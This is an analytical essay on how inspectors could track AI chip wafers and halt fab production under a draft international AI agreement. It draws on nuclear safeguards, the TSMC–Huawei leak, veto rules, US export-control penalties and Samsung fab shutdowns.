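The accuracy inspectors need depends on how few hidden chips could complete a prohibited training run. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP. The prohibited level is 100 times higher, so 1,000 H100s would reach it in 7.3 × 100 × 16 ÷ 1,000 = 11.7 days if the owner could link them without losing speed.

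To convert these chips into wafers, start with the area. A 300-millimetre wafer covers 70,686 square millimetres and an H100 die covers 814, so 86 dies would fit if none of the area were wasted. But the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, which leaves incomplete dies around the edge. Engineers estimate this loss by dividing the wafer's circumference by the square root of twice the die area:

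70,686 ÷ 814 − (π × 300) ÷ √(2 × 814) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

The saw also requires a narrow gap between dies, so 60 dies per wafer is a reasonable round number. Not all of them will work, and the share that does, called the yield, is closely guarded. Nvidia sells the H100 with some of its processing cores switched off, so a die with a small fault can still be sold. The table shows how the number of wafers changes with the yield, ignoring chips ruined in packaging.

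| Yield | Usable dies per wafer | Wafers needed for 1,000 chips | Share of 100,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 34 | 0.034% |
| 67% | 40 | 25 | 0.025% |
| 80% | 48 | 21 | 0.021% |
| 90% | 54 | 19 | 0.019% |

At a yield of two-thirds, 1,000 chips take 25 wafers, which fill one carrier. A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month fills 4,000 carriers. Inspectors who reconciled wafer counts every month would have to notice one missing carrier in 4,000, an accuracy of 0.025 percent. If someone removed the same 25 wafers over a year, inspectors would have to notice about two missing wafers a month, or one in 48,000.

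The 40 usable dies from one missing wafer would make a cluster well above the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft allows outside declared facilities. That cluster could reach the prohibited training level in 292 days. Inspectors therefore couldn't accept even a small percentage of missing wafers, and would have to treat every unexplained gap as a possible violation.

Nuclear inspectors cannot expect a plant's accounts to balance exactly. The IAEA takes the material a plant had at the start of a period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left and compares the result with what its inspectors measure. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for". In plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder, even an honest operator will have a difference, because weighing and sampling are never exact. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement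 error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

Wafers are separate, numbered objects, like the fuel assemblies that the IAEA tracks by serial number, so an honest fab should be able to account for every one. A plant that counts objects can achieve the required accuracy of one in 48,000, which a plant that has to weigh powder could not.

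### Why wafers and scrap are safer to count than chips

For any period, the wafers in a fab should satisfy a simple balance:

wafers at the start + wafers that entered = wafers that left + wafers scrapped + wafers still inside

A similar balance applies to the dies on each probed wafer:

positions on the wafer = good dies + rejected dies

Neither balance includes a yield estimate. An inspector who counted only finished chips would need one to judge whether the count was plausible. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers of AI processors in a month, with 600,000 die positions. At a true yield of 70 percent, 420,000 dies work. If the operator reports 69 percent, 6,000 working dies go unrecorded, six times as many as the hidden cluster needs.

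Yield varies between lots and usually improves as engineers gain experience with a process, so an outsider could not tell a yield of 69 percent from one of 70. An inspector relying on the yield figure would have to know the true yield to within 0.17 percentage points to notice 1,000 missing dies. If the operator has to hand over every rejected die, it can't conceal missing dies by understating the yield. It could still put working dies among the rejects, or replace missing dies with worthless ones from another wafer. Inspectors would find some of these substitutions by testing a sample and reading identifiers, if the fab also writes them into rejected dies.

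Counting HBM stacks adds a limit that does not depend on the processor fab. An H100 has five working stacks. Suppose a packager receives 500,000 stacks, has 20,000 left over or scrapped, and reports 95,000 finished H100s. Those chips contain 475,000 stacks, so 5,000 are missing, enough for 1,000 undeclared chips. The stacks come from other companies, often in other countries, so hiding the shortage would require help from the packager or the memory supplier as well as the fab.

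This count also has weaknesses. Failed packaging can ruin good memory along with the processor, so the packager would have to keep failed assemblies for inspection. Someone could use stacks hoarded before tracking began. The count also doesn't cover processors that don't use HBM.

### Gates, cameras and resident inspectors

Inspectors could watch a plant from its gates, rely on cameras and seals between visits, or work permanently inside it. Gate checks are the least intrusive, and the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, used them at each other's missile plants for 13 years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both countries to destroy their missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To confirm that production had stopped, Soviet inspectors went to Magna in Utah and American inspectors to Votkinsk in Russia (The Moscow Times, 2012). Each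 side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

The inspectors stayed outside the factory, watched its fence and checked objects large enough to be banned missiles. Votkinsk was the harder site, because it had produced the banned SS-20 and still produced the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to FAS, American inspectors used an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside its railcar. They could then identify the missile without opening its container.

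The two governments took most of two years to agree on the equipment. Inspections began in July 1988, and portal monitoring was a major topic in the first 18 months of their commission for treaty disputes, according to FAS. They signed an agreement on equipment and procedures in December 1989. Soviet officials still objected to CargoScan, and it did not start operating until March 1990, after changes that met their concerns without reducing what it was allowed to measure, FAS reports. CargoScan had to distinguish only two missiles, and negotiators for a chip agreement would have to settle many more kinds of equipment and data.

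X-raying works for missiles because a missile's dimensions limit what it can do, but a chip's abilities depend on patterns far too small for a cargo scanner to show. Weight is even less useful. A bare H100 die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 1,000 of them weigh about 1.5 kilograms and take up less than a litre. No vehicle scale would detect their absence from a lorry full of phone processors.

A gate check at a fab would therefore have to cover every bag and box. It could still show whether the sealed containers that leave match the declared shipments, and whether any chipmaking machines have come or gone. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* required the host's escort to satisfy the monitors that any vehicle leaving a monitored plant without declared missiles carried none. A fab could have the same duty for each container it declares free of AI chips.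 But gate checks alone cannot establish how many wafers the plant has made.

Cameras and seals would help track what a plant produces. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world. After nuclear inspectors count stored material, they seal the container or leave a camera on it, and the count remains valid as long as nobody touches the material. In a fab, this would work well for stores of blank wafers, masks, scrap and finished dies, but less well on the production floor, where machines move thousands of carriers all day.

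Periodic audits could partly make up for this because chips take months to make. If a wafer spends three months in production, monthly unannounced audits would have about three chances to find an undeclared lot. But a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month would have around 300,000 in production, in at least 12,000 carriers. The inspectors would need scanners that could check all the carriers automatically, since a small sample would almost certainly miss the one holding the undeclared lot.

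Resident inspectors with access to the plant's data could compare lot records with machine logs every day and question staff about discrepancies. They would also have the best chance of noticing if the plant was making AI chips under a phone processor's name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. A team of 30 at each, as at Votkinsk, would total fewer than 600 people, plus more for memory and packaging plants. That is affordable for an agreement of this importance, so staffing is a smaller obstacle than access.

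Baker combines several of these methods in a hypothetical system with at least five layers of defence against hidden chips, and tentatively considers it highly reliable. However, that judgment concerns attempts to hide very large numbers of chips, and a single carrier is enough to violate the draft's limits.

The nuclear record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Governments may have been deterred by good accounting, or they may have found it easier to build secret plants. Nobody has tested the accounting against a determined attempt at a declared site. The technical body would have to decide how much access makes tracking acceptable. Gate checks alone look too weak for a large fab that mixes AI chips with other products.

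### Counting without learning process secrets

Chipmakers have good reason to fear that inspectors who can see their data might steal it. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC screens, nacicankaya reports. TSMC also dismissed several employees, according to The Decoder. A dishonest inspector with a camera and a terminal could do the same and pass the pictures to a rival company or government. Punishing the inspector under trade-secret law would not make the information secret again.

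Inspectors can count a plant's output without most of the information a spy would want. The valuable secrets are the recipes, which include temperatures, gas mixtures and exposure settings, and the measurements that engineers use to improve them. Inspectors need the lot number, the wafer identifiers, the design's entry in the register and the lot's location. A plant could give them a terminal that displays only these fields, in a room where phones are banned. The draft already sets a similar restriction for inspectors of training runs, who may not remove storage devices or data from the site.

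Cameras could cover exits and storage racks without showing the machines' screens. Baker describes how host countries protected secrets during inspections under the START I missile treaty. Escorts stayed with the inspectors, and the host supplied some of the equipment and checked the rest. The inspectors could also test the equipment for tampering. A fab could use the same arrangement for scanners that read carrier labels.

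Yield is harder to keep secret, because anyone who counts good and rejected dies can work it out. A plant could report only combined totals for several products, but then a surplus in one could hide a shortage in another. It would be better to give a few inspectors the figures for each lot without the customer's name. Even that would reveal a good deal about large customers with recognisable designs.

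Fingerprints could limit how much the inspectors see. Each day the plant would give them a fingerprint of its complete records but keep the records. The inspectors would later choose some lots at random, ask for the full data, and check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had altered it since. But if only one lot were false and they opened 1 percent of the lots, they would have only a 1 percent chance of choosing it. The method would therefore catch widespread falsification, but the wafer balance would still have to include every wafer.

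### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The largest known leak of AI processor dies from a fab, in which Huawei obtained dies made by TSMC, would not have left a gap in the wafer count. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020. The Canadian firm TechInsights discovered the leak in October 2024, when it took apart an Ascend 910B processor. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips with a matching design. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

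The quantity was far larger than a few stolen carriers could hold. Gregory Allen's estimate of more than two million dies is the lower of two published figures. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in 2025 that TSMC had made almost three million chips that matched Sophgo's order and had probably gone to Huawei. Even with 80 good dies on every wafer, two million dies would require 25,000 wafers, enough to fill 1,000 carriers.

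As far as anyone has reported, TSMC made these wafers to order and delivered them to the paying customer. The false information was in the first record, which describes what a design is for and who wants it. Under a tracking system, inspectors would have examined the layout before production and could have recognised a data-centre processor. They would then have followed the dies to a packaging plant and the finished chips to a declared data centre. A false customer name would therefore have been much less useful.

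In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. By the end of 2025, the department had not announced a penalty against TSMC.

The Commerce Department also changed the rules for foundries, which make chips for other companies. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Two months later it issued due-diligence rules for foundries generally. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip within the 16- or 14-nanometre export limit is a controlled data-centre chip that needs a licence.

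A foundry can overcome this presumption if the US government has approved the chip's designer or the designer qualifies for authorised status. It can also do so if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either an approved packaging company must confirm the count, or the foundry must confirm it while working outside China and other restricted countries. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

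The transistor limit is a practical answer to secrecy because a foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count without studying the circuit. It multiplies the area of the die by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. On a 7-nanometre process with about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, any die larger than about 330 square millimetres exceeds the limit of 30 billion. The die in Huawei's processor is well above that size. If the rule had been in force earlier, Sophgo's order would have needed a licence or an approved designer.

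The Commerce Department issued these requirements as an interim final rule, and they were still in force at the start of 2026. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, a much broader set of chip export controls from January 2025, but it left the foundry requirements in place. They resemble the start of a tracking system, because the foundry has to show that a chip is harmless before shipping it. But the government relies on declarations by the foundry, the designer and the packager, and the rules do not require anyone to track the finished chips to a data centre.

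## Deciding that a plant cannot be tracked

Inspectors can collect every record a plant has and still disagree about whether they are good enough. Under the halt rule, the technical body decides when production may continue, but Article VI does not say who decides that tracking has failed. Scher and colleagues were clearer about installed chips, which owners must switch off only once the technical body judges that it cannot verify their use. A data centre can therefore keep running until the technical body objects, but a closed plant appears to need the body's approval to reopen.

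Read literally, Article VI would close every AI chip plant in the member countries on the day the agreement took effect, because the technical body could not have approved any of them yet. Governments get 120 days to declare their existing clusters, but there is no grace period for plants. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend a general shutdown, since they write in their notes that the design "invites chip production to continue".

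They also do not define "acceptable", set a deadline for the technical body to answer a request to reopen a plant, or provide for an appeal. By contrast, a government must acknowledge another's complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The government of a closed plant could use this complaints procedure, but an unresolved complaint goes to the two-member Executive Council, and one member may be the government that kept the plant closed.

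An approval has no expiry date either. Once the technical body has accepted a plant, production can continue until somebody decides that the tracking has failed. Closure is therefore the default only before the first approval.

### How a veto could close a plant or keep it open

If the technical body approved the tracking at an SMIC fab in Shanghai, the United States could veto the approval without giving a reason, and the fab would stay closed. China could do the same to TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The Executive Council could not overrule either veto, because its own decisions require consensus. The Council may delegate powers to the technical body, but the veto applies to delegated decisions too.

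Fear of retaliation might restrain both governments, but other chipmaking countries could not retaliate. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it, much as it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan would then have no seat on the Executive Council, and China could veto approvals for Taiwan's fabs, which make most of the world's advanced AI processors. South Korea, home to two of the three HBM producers, would also have no seat at first.

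A mutual closure might suit one side, because both governments would stop getting new chips but keep the ones they have. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, a closure would hold China's share of frontier AI chips at about 5.5 percent. A rival that liked this split could turn the halt rule into a production moratorium by vetoing every approval.

A veto could also keep a plant open. Suppose inspectors approve a Chinese fab and discover a year later that wafers are missing. If the technical body has to decide that tracking has failed, China can veto the decision. The United States could ask the Executive Council to find a violation, but that would apparently need China's vote. Without it, the United States would have to act alone, starting with trade restrictions or sanctions. Article XII allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, on credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence.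 The draft presumes that aim when someone breaks the training limits, but not when a plant makes untracked chips, so the United States would have to argue that the untracked chips were connected to that aim.

Approvals that expired every 90 days would solve the second problem, because an untracked plant would close without inspectors having to make a finding that could be vetoed. But a rival could then close a plant by vetoing its renewal. As long as the veto covers individual plants, any change that helps inspectors close a plant also helps a rival close one.

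It would be better to limit the veto to the general tracking standard and let a decision about a single plant stand unless both Council members reject it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a similar rule since 1995. A panel's ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's, but they require consensus to start one.

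The WTO's later history shows how a government can get around such a rule. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked enough members to hear new cases since December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The halt rule would have a similar weak point, because the Executive Council has to agree on a Director-General for each four-year term.

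In some emergencies, the draft lets the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days without the Council's approval. This power does not cover Article VI. Extending it to that article and to single plants would let the Director-General close a plant long enough for inspectors to count everything inside before a veto could take effect.

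### Three reasons why tracking fails

A halt makes most sense when a government refuses access, because that government can end the problem in a day by letting inspectors in. Refusal is also easy to establish, since inspectors only have to show that they asked to enter and could not. Scher and colleagues cover this case for training runs, treating withheld data as a ground for refusing permission. The difficulty comes afterwards, because a government that keeps inspectors out can also prevent them from confirming that production has stopped.

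A plant may instead cooperate fully and still have poor records. Perhaps its engineers never logged their test wafers, or its packaging line mixes dies from several lots. The managers can fix these problems, but doing so takes weeks or months. In the meantime, inspectors could let production continue and keep the finished dies in a sealed store. This would prevent new losses of finished dies and cost much less than idling the fab, but it would not recover anything already missing.

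In the third case, nobody knows how to track the product well enough, or how to do so without exposing the manufacturing process. Neither the government nor the plant can solve this quickly. Baker argues that governments need to develop methods that protect secrets before they can expect others to accept inspections. He mainly discusses data centres, but the argument applies equally to fabs. The draft makes the technical body lead research on monitoring how chips are used, but has no similar programme for monitoring production. Without one, a plant could stay closed for years while its owner guessed at what the technical body might accept.

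Stopping production does not remove the need for such methods either. The website notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concede that even a ban on all new AI chips would require some monitoring to check that plants were making only other products.

If the remedy is the same in all three cases, a government gains nothing by disguising a refusal as a technical problem. If cooperative plants got six extra months, for instance, a government with something to hide could claim that cameras would contaminate its clean rooms. The technical body could limit such claims by giving extra time only to plants that inspectors have already entered.

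### Existing penalties for blocked inspections

Several American rules already penalise companies when a foreign government blocks an inspection. The one most similar to the halt rule covers end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign company to see whether it exists and uses American goods as declared. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export-control office toughened the consequences of a failed check in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). A check can fail because officials cannot find the company, the host government does not schedule the visit, or the company cannot produce the goods or adequate records.

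The office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also set deadlines. According to *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022), by the law firm Thompson Hine, a company goes on the Unverified List if its government has prevented a check for 60 days after the request. The company then loses access to licence exceptions, and exporters must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. A further 60-day process can put the company on the stricter Entity List. The Bureau explicitly allows a listing for circumstances outside a company's control.

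On 7 October 2022 the bureau put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, including YMTC, the country's largest maker of flash memory. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Ten weeks later, the bureau announced in *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) that it had verified 26 parties in China and one in Pakistan and removed them from the list. It also moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia had prevented timely checks. These were the first such listings under the new policy, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022).

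The deadline seems to have worked on China and failed on Russia. Chinese companies still bought a great deal of American technology, while Russia was already under heavy sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine and had less to lose. This is only one round of checks, and some of the Chinese visits might have happened anyway. But the difference suggests that a halt would put little pressure on a government that already expected to do without foreign customers and suppliers.

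The voting rule for the Entity List resembles the draft's veto. A committee of several US departments adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. However, these departments all answer to the same president, which would not be true of the two members of the Executive Council.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 gave governments much longer to cooperate. It applies to companies whose shares trade in the United States and whose auditors the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, cannot inspect because of a foreign government's position. The Securities and Exchange Commission must ban trading in a company's shares if its auditor goes uninspected for three consecutive years. China had resisted these inspections for more than a decade, partly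 on grounds of state secrecy. In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

The two sides signed an access agreement in August 2022. It lets the PCAOB alone choose which firms and audits to inspect, and allows its staff to see complete audit papers and interview the auditors. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China would honour the agreement. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding, before any company had reached the three-year limit. Later that month, Congress shortened the limit to two years.

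This is better evidence that a credible penalty can secure access, because China had refused for so long. Even so, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Some plant owners might likewise prefer to give up AI chips and keep their secrets. The PCAOB also found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits covered by its first reports, published in May 2023. A chip plant could similarly let inspectors in and then fail because of its records.

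Neither rule halts a factory. Validated end-user status is closer to the technical body's approval because it applied to particular fabs. It allowed foreign companies to bring American chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants without individual licences, provided the plants met ongoing security commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*.

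The United States withdrew the permissions in 2025. *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses*, by the distributor IBS Electronics, dates the rule for Samsung, SK Hynix and a former Intel plant in Dalian to 2 September, effective 31 December. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC also lost its permission for its Nanjing fab. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC then received licences for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. allows TSMC to import chipmaking equipment to its China fabs*, and they must now apply every year. Outlook Business' *US Revokes Export Exemptions for Samsung & SK Hynix* reported that Washington would license equipment to maintain existing fabs but not to upgrade or expand them.

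The 120 days' notice and the limited licences show that a government can tighten a plant's permission without shutting the plant. But the Commerce Department justified the withdrawal as closing a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, not as a response to failed inspections. An owner who depended on an Executive Council member's approval would have reason to fear losing it for similar commercial reasons.

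### Choices the annex would have to make

Nuclear safeguards divide the burden of proof. As Baker describes them, states declare their material and inspectors verify the declarations. The halt rule puts more of the burden on the plant, which has to satisfy the technical body before it may operate. To see why governments might disagree about this, let p be the probability that missing wafers have gone to a secret project, H the harm that would follow and C the cost of closing the plant. Closing it is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, or

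p > C ÷ H

A government that fears human extinction from superintelligence will close the plant even if p is tiny. Another government could accept the same estimate of p and refuse to close it, because it thinks H is smaller. More evidence about the wafers would not settle that disagreement, so negotiators need to agree on the burden of proof in advance.

They should also set the tolerated loss as a number of wafers, because a percentage gives the largest fabs the largest allowance. One percent of 100,000 wafers is 1,000, and about 25 wafers can supply enough chips for a prohibited training run in under two weeks. A plant could have a short period to explain any gap, but the permanent allowance for unexplained wafers would have to be close to zero.

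Plants will need a grace period at the start, since none could have approved tracking on the first day. The draft's 120 days for existing chips is a reasonable model, and roughly matches the time a wafer spends in production. The October 2022 export rule had a similar but shorter provision, which let goods already on their way to a newly listed company travel under the old terms for a month. Plants should record every wafer from the first day of the grace period, even if inspectors cannot yet check the records, because inspectors may be unable to fill a gap later, as the IAEA found in Iran.

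The technical body could also approve only part of a plant's production. It might let a fab finish the wafers already inside but start no new ones, or let it produce only for a packaging plant with good tracking. Partial approval would work best where the weak point is easy to isolate. It would not help if inspectors doubted the fab's central database, because every product relies on the same records.

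Each plant could appeal a refusal to a small independent panel of chip engineers from countries without a seat on the Executive Council. The panel would need access to the inspectors' evidence and a deadline of perhaps two weeks. It could decide whether the technical body had applied the published standard, which is a narrower question than whether the plant is safe. But a Council member could ignore the panel as long as members can veto decisions on individual plants. Plants might also be able to appeal in national courts, depending on each country's law.

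### Three invented plants

If three fabs each process 10,000 wafers of AI processors a month and get 40 usable dies from each wafer, each fab could supply 400,000 chips a month, worth about $12.4 billion at the draft's price for an H100.

Inspectors at the first fab can go anywhere, read every machine log and account for every wafer and die, so the technical body should approve it. If a rival vetoes the approval, the world loses up to $12.4 billion worth of chips a month, and other owners learn that openness does not protect them. The opposite mistake would be to approve a fab whose staff had falsified several sets of records so that they matched. Hidden chips would then come from a plant that everyone trusted, so inspectors should keep making surprise counts after approval.

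The second fab refuses to admit inspectors. The technical body should find that tracking is not in place, without having to show that any wafers are missing. If the fab was making only what it declared, halting it costs as much as halting the first fab, but the host government can end the loss by letting inspectors in. If the technical body wrongly lets the fab run, as many as 400,000 chips a month could escape monitoring. A challenge inspection might reveal what the fab is making, but the host would have to approve the inspectors and might be able to veto the visit.

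Staff at the third fab cooperate, but inspectors can account for only 99 percent of its wafers. The other 100 wafers a month contain about 4,000 usable dies. If the owner had the memory and packaging those dies need and could link the chips without losing speed, they would reach the prohibited training level in about three days. The technical body should refuse full approval, hold the finished dies in a sealed store and give the fab perhaps 30 days to find the missing wafers. If the fab cannot find them, it should stop making new AI wafers.

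During those 30 days, inspectors could also check the memory supply. Turning 4,000 dies into H100s takes 20,000 stacks of HBM, so if all the memory were accounted for, that would suggest nobody had made working chips from the dies yet. Closing the fab for a month over a bookkeeping error would delay $12.4 billion worth of chips because of wafers worth about $1 million. But if someone were taking 100 wafers a month, letting the fab run for a year would put 48,000 processors outside the agreement's control.

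## Stopping production and checking that it stays stopped

The halt rule stops only AI chips, so inspectors have to check what a mixed fab is still making during a halt. They cannot do this if the owner refuses to let them in, and such a refusal is one of the main reasons for ordering a halt. Governments could respond by closing the whole plant, insisting on enough access to check what it makes, or cutting off the memory and packaging needed to turn a bare die into an AI chip.

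### Closing part of a plant or all of it

Closing the whole plant is the easiest remedy to check from outside. But it goes beyond the wording of Article VI, and most of the lost output would have nothing to do with AI.

Inspectors need less access to confirm the product mix than to track every chip. They could lock the masks for AI designs in a sealed store, check that every mask in use belongs to a permitted design, and read the lithography logs to see which masks exposed each lot. Opening carriers at random would add little. A fab that declares 88,000 phone wafers a month would fill 3,520 carriers, and if one of them held AI wafers, inspectors who opened 300 would have only a 9 percent chance of finding it.

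A plant that grants this much access is already close to acceptable tracking. A partial halt therefore suits a cooperative plant with poor records, but it would be almost impossible to check at a plant that keeps inspectors out. Scher and colleagues, discussing data centres, mention that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. A similar rule for plants that refuse inspectors could let the owner of a mixed fab choose between making its other products with inspectors present and closing the plant.

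Cutting off memory and packaging would stop the production of finished AI chips without anyone entering the fab. In 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell wafers from Arizona still had to travel to Taiwan for packaging, so a packager there could have refused them. But the fab could keep making dies and store them. At 10,000 AI wafers a month, it would add 400,000 dies a month to the store, ready for any packager willing to take them. The method also works only if different governments control the fab and its suppliers. That would no longer be true in China if CXMT succeeds in making HBM.

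*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says it would be simple to stop producing new AI chips and feasible to confirm that any remaining production is of other kinds of chips. Scher and colleagues are more cautious in their notes on Article VI, conceding that even a total ban would need some monitoring of plants. A government would therefore still need inspections under a stricter halt, unless it closed the plant completely.

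### Winding down a fab

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown of a data centre reliable because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. But cutting the power to a fab would ruin the wafers inside and could damage the machines, so its operator has to shut it down in stages.

Samsung began winding down chip production in May 2026, ahead of a planned 18-day strike at its South Korean plants. An industry expert said in The Korea Herald's *Samsung enters emergency mode ahead of chip union strike* that fabs have to start adjusting production a week before a strike. Samsung reportedly reduced the number of new wafers and put lithography, etching and cleaning machines on standby, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*.

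The Korean term for this is "warm-down". Kim explains in *삼성전자 경제적 손실 이미 시작… ‘웜다운’ 작업 착수* that a sudden stop upsets the temperature and pressure inside the machines, so staff cool them slowly or reduce their workload. The union suspended the strike on 20 May (The Straits Times, *Samsung union shelves strike plan on tentative deal*), so the wind-down never became a full stop.

Two of Samsung's preparations would worry an inspector. The company gave priority to HBM and its most advanced chips because they are worth the most, but these are the products that the halt rule would stop. Kim writes that staff also reportedly removed about 15,000 wafer boxes, which could hold up to 375,000 wafers, from the automated handling system at one memory line. Once a box leaves the overhead rail, the factory's software no longer records its position automatically, so inspectors would have to seal it or count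 its contents by hand.

A halt under Article VI should therefore begin with a count. On the day of the order, inspectors would take a fingerprint of the lot records and machine logs, and seal the stores of blank wafers and AI masks. With a week's warning, the operator could move wafers before the count. After the count, the fab would start no new AI wafers.

Output would continue for months if nothing else changed. Engineers commonly allow 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so a processor with 70 layers takes roughly 70 to 105 days, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. HBM takes longer. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in 2024 that it needed more than six months from the first wafer to the finished stack.

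With a production time of three months, a fab that starts 10,000 AI wafers a month has about 30,000 in production at any time. If it finished them all after the halt, they would yield another 1.2 million usable dies, worth about $37 billion at the draft's price for H100s. The draft does not say what should happen to these wafers, and the technical body could have the operator finish, store or destroy them.

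Finishing the wafers preserves their value, and inspectors could put the dies straight into a sealed store. But the plant would go on making AI processors for three months under an order to stop. Staff could instead store the half-made wafers in sealed carriers filled with nitrogen. They would first have to bring each lot to a safe stopping point, because some steps have to follow each other within hours or the exposed surface deteriorates. Destroying the wafers would leave nothing to guard, but at $10,000 for a finished wafer, destroying 30,000 would cost up to $300 million. That makes sense only if the plant has little prospect of reopening.

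Lithography machines are the best machines to seal, because every wafer returns to them for each layer and a fab has far fewer of them than of etching or deposition machines. Inspectors could seal the opening where wafers enter, which would let the machine stay under vacuum and at a stable temperature. For a longer halt, they could remove a part that is hard to replace and store it in another country. In a partial halt, inspectors could not seal the machines or remove parts, because the same machines would still be needed to print the phone wafers. They would have to rely on sealing the masks.

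The building has to stay in operation while production is stopped. Fabs store silane, which catches fire in air, and arsine, which is highly poisonous, so the gas detectors, exhaust systems and fire protection must keep running. The clean-room fans must also run to keep dust and moisture away from the machines.

A court ruling on the Samsung strike indicates how many people this takes. The Suwon District Court ordered the unions to keep maintenance work at normal levels, which meant about 7,000 employees had to stay, according to *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks* (Song, 2026). The court also accepted that loading new wafers and managing their flow through the fab counted as maintenance. The two sides then disagreed about what "normal" meant. The union's lawyers argued that weekend or holiday staffing was enough, while Samsung wanted weekday staffing on weekdays, according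 to Segye Ilbo's *“핵심설비 손상은 회복할 수 없는 손해”… 파업방식 직접 제약*.

An operator under a halt could use the court's reasoning to keep feeding wafers into the line. Some machines do need test wafers to keep working, so the annex would have to define maintenance and limit it to wafers without a working chip design. Engineers might also use the idle machines to improve the manufacturing process. Article VIII of the draft restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, but somebody would have to check the engineers' work.

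Finally, inspectors would count the finished dies, memory stacks and packaged chips in stock. These should leave the site if possible, since they are the easiest items to use quickly if the halt breaks down.

### What earlier stoppages cost

Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, stopped on 16 February 2021, when a winter storm cut off power and water. It was the first time one of the company's chip plants had stopped completely, according to Asia Economy. Jeong reported in *Samsung's US Austin Factory Shutdown 'Prolonged'... "Time Needed Until Resumption"* that the plant still had no restart date nearly 20 days later.

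Samsung told investors that output had returned to 90 percent on 31 March, 43 days after the stoppage began. The Korea Times (2021) reported that the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, or up to $360 million. That is between $3,800 and $5,000 a wafer. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* describes a shutdown of four weeks, and Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown* describes one of six. The difference is probably due to whether the recovery period is included.

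The Austin outage could have been worse. A Samsung executive told investors that it had been announced in advance, so the company had time to prepare. An unannounced stoppage can do great damage in minutes. In 2018, a power cut stopped Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex for 28 minutes and cost about 50 billion won, according to The Korea Herald.

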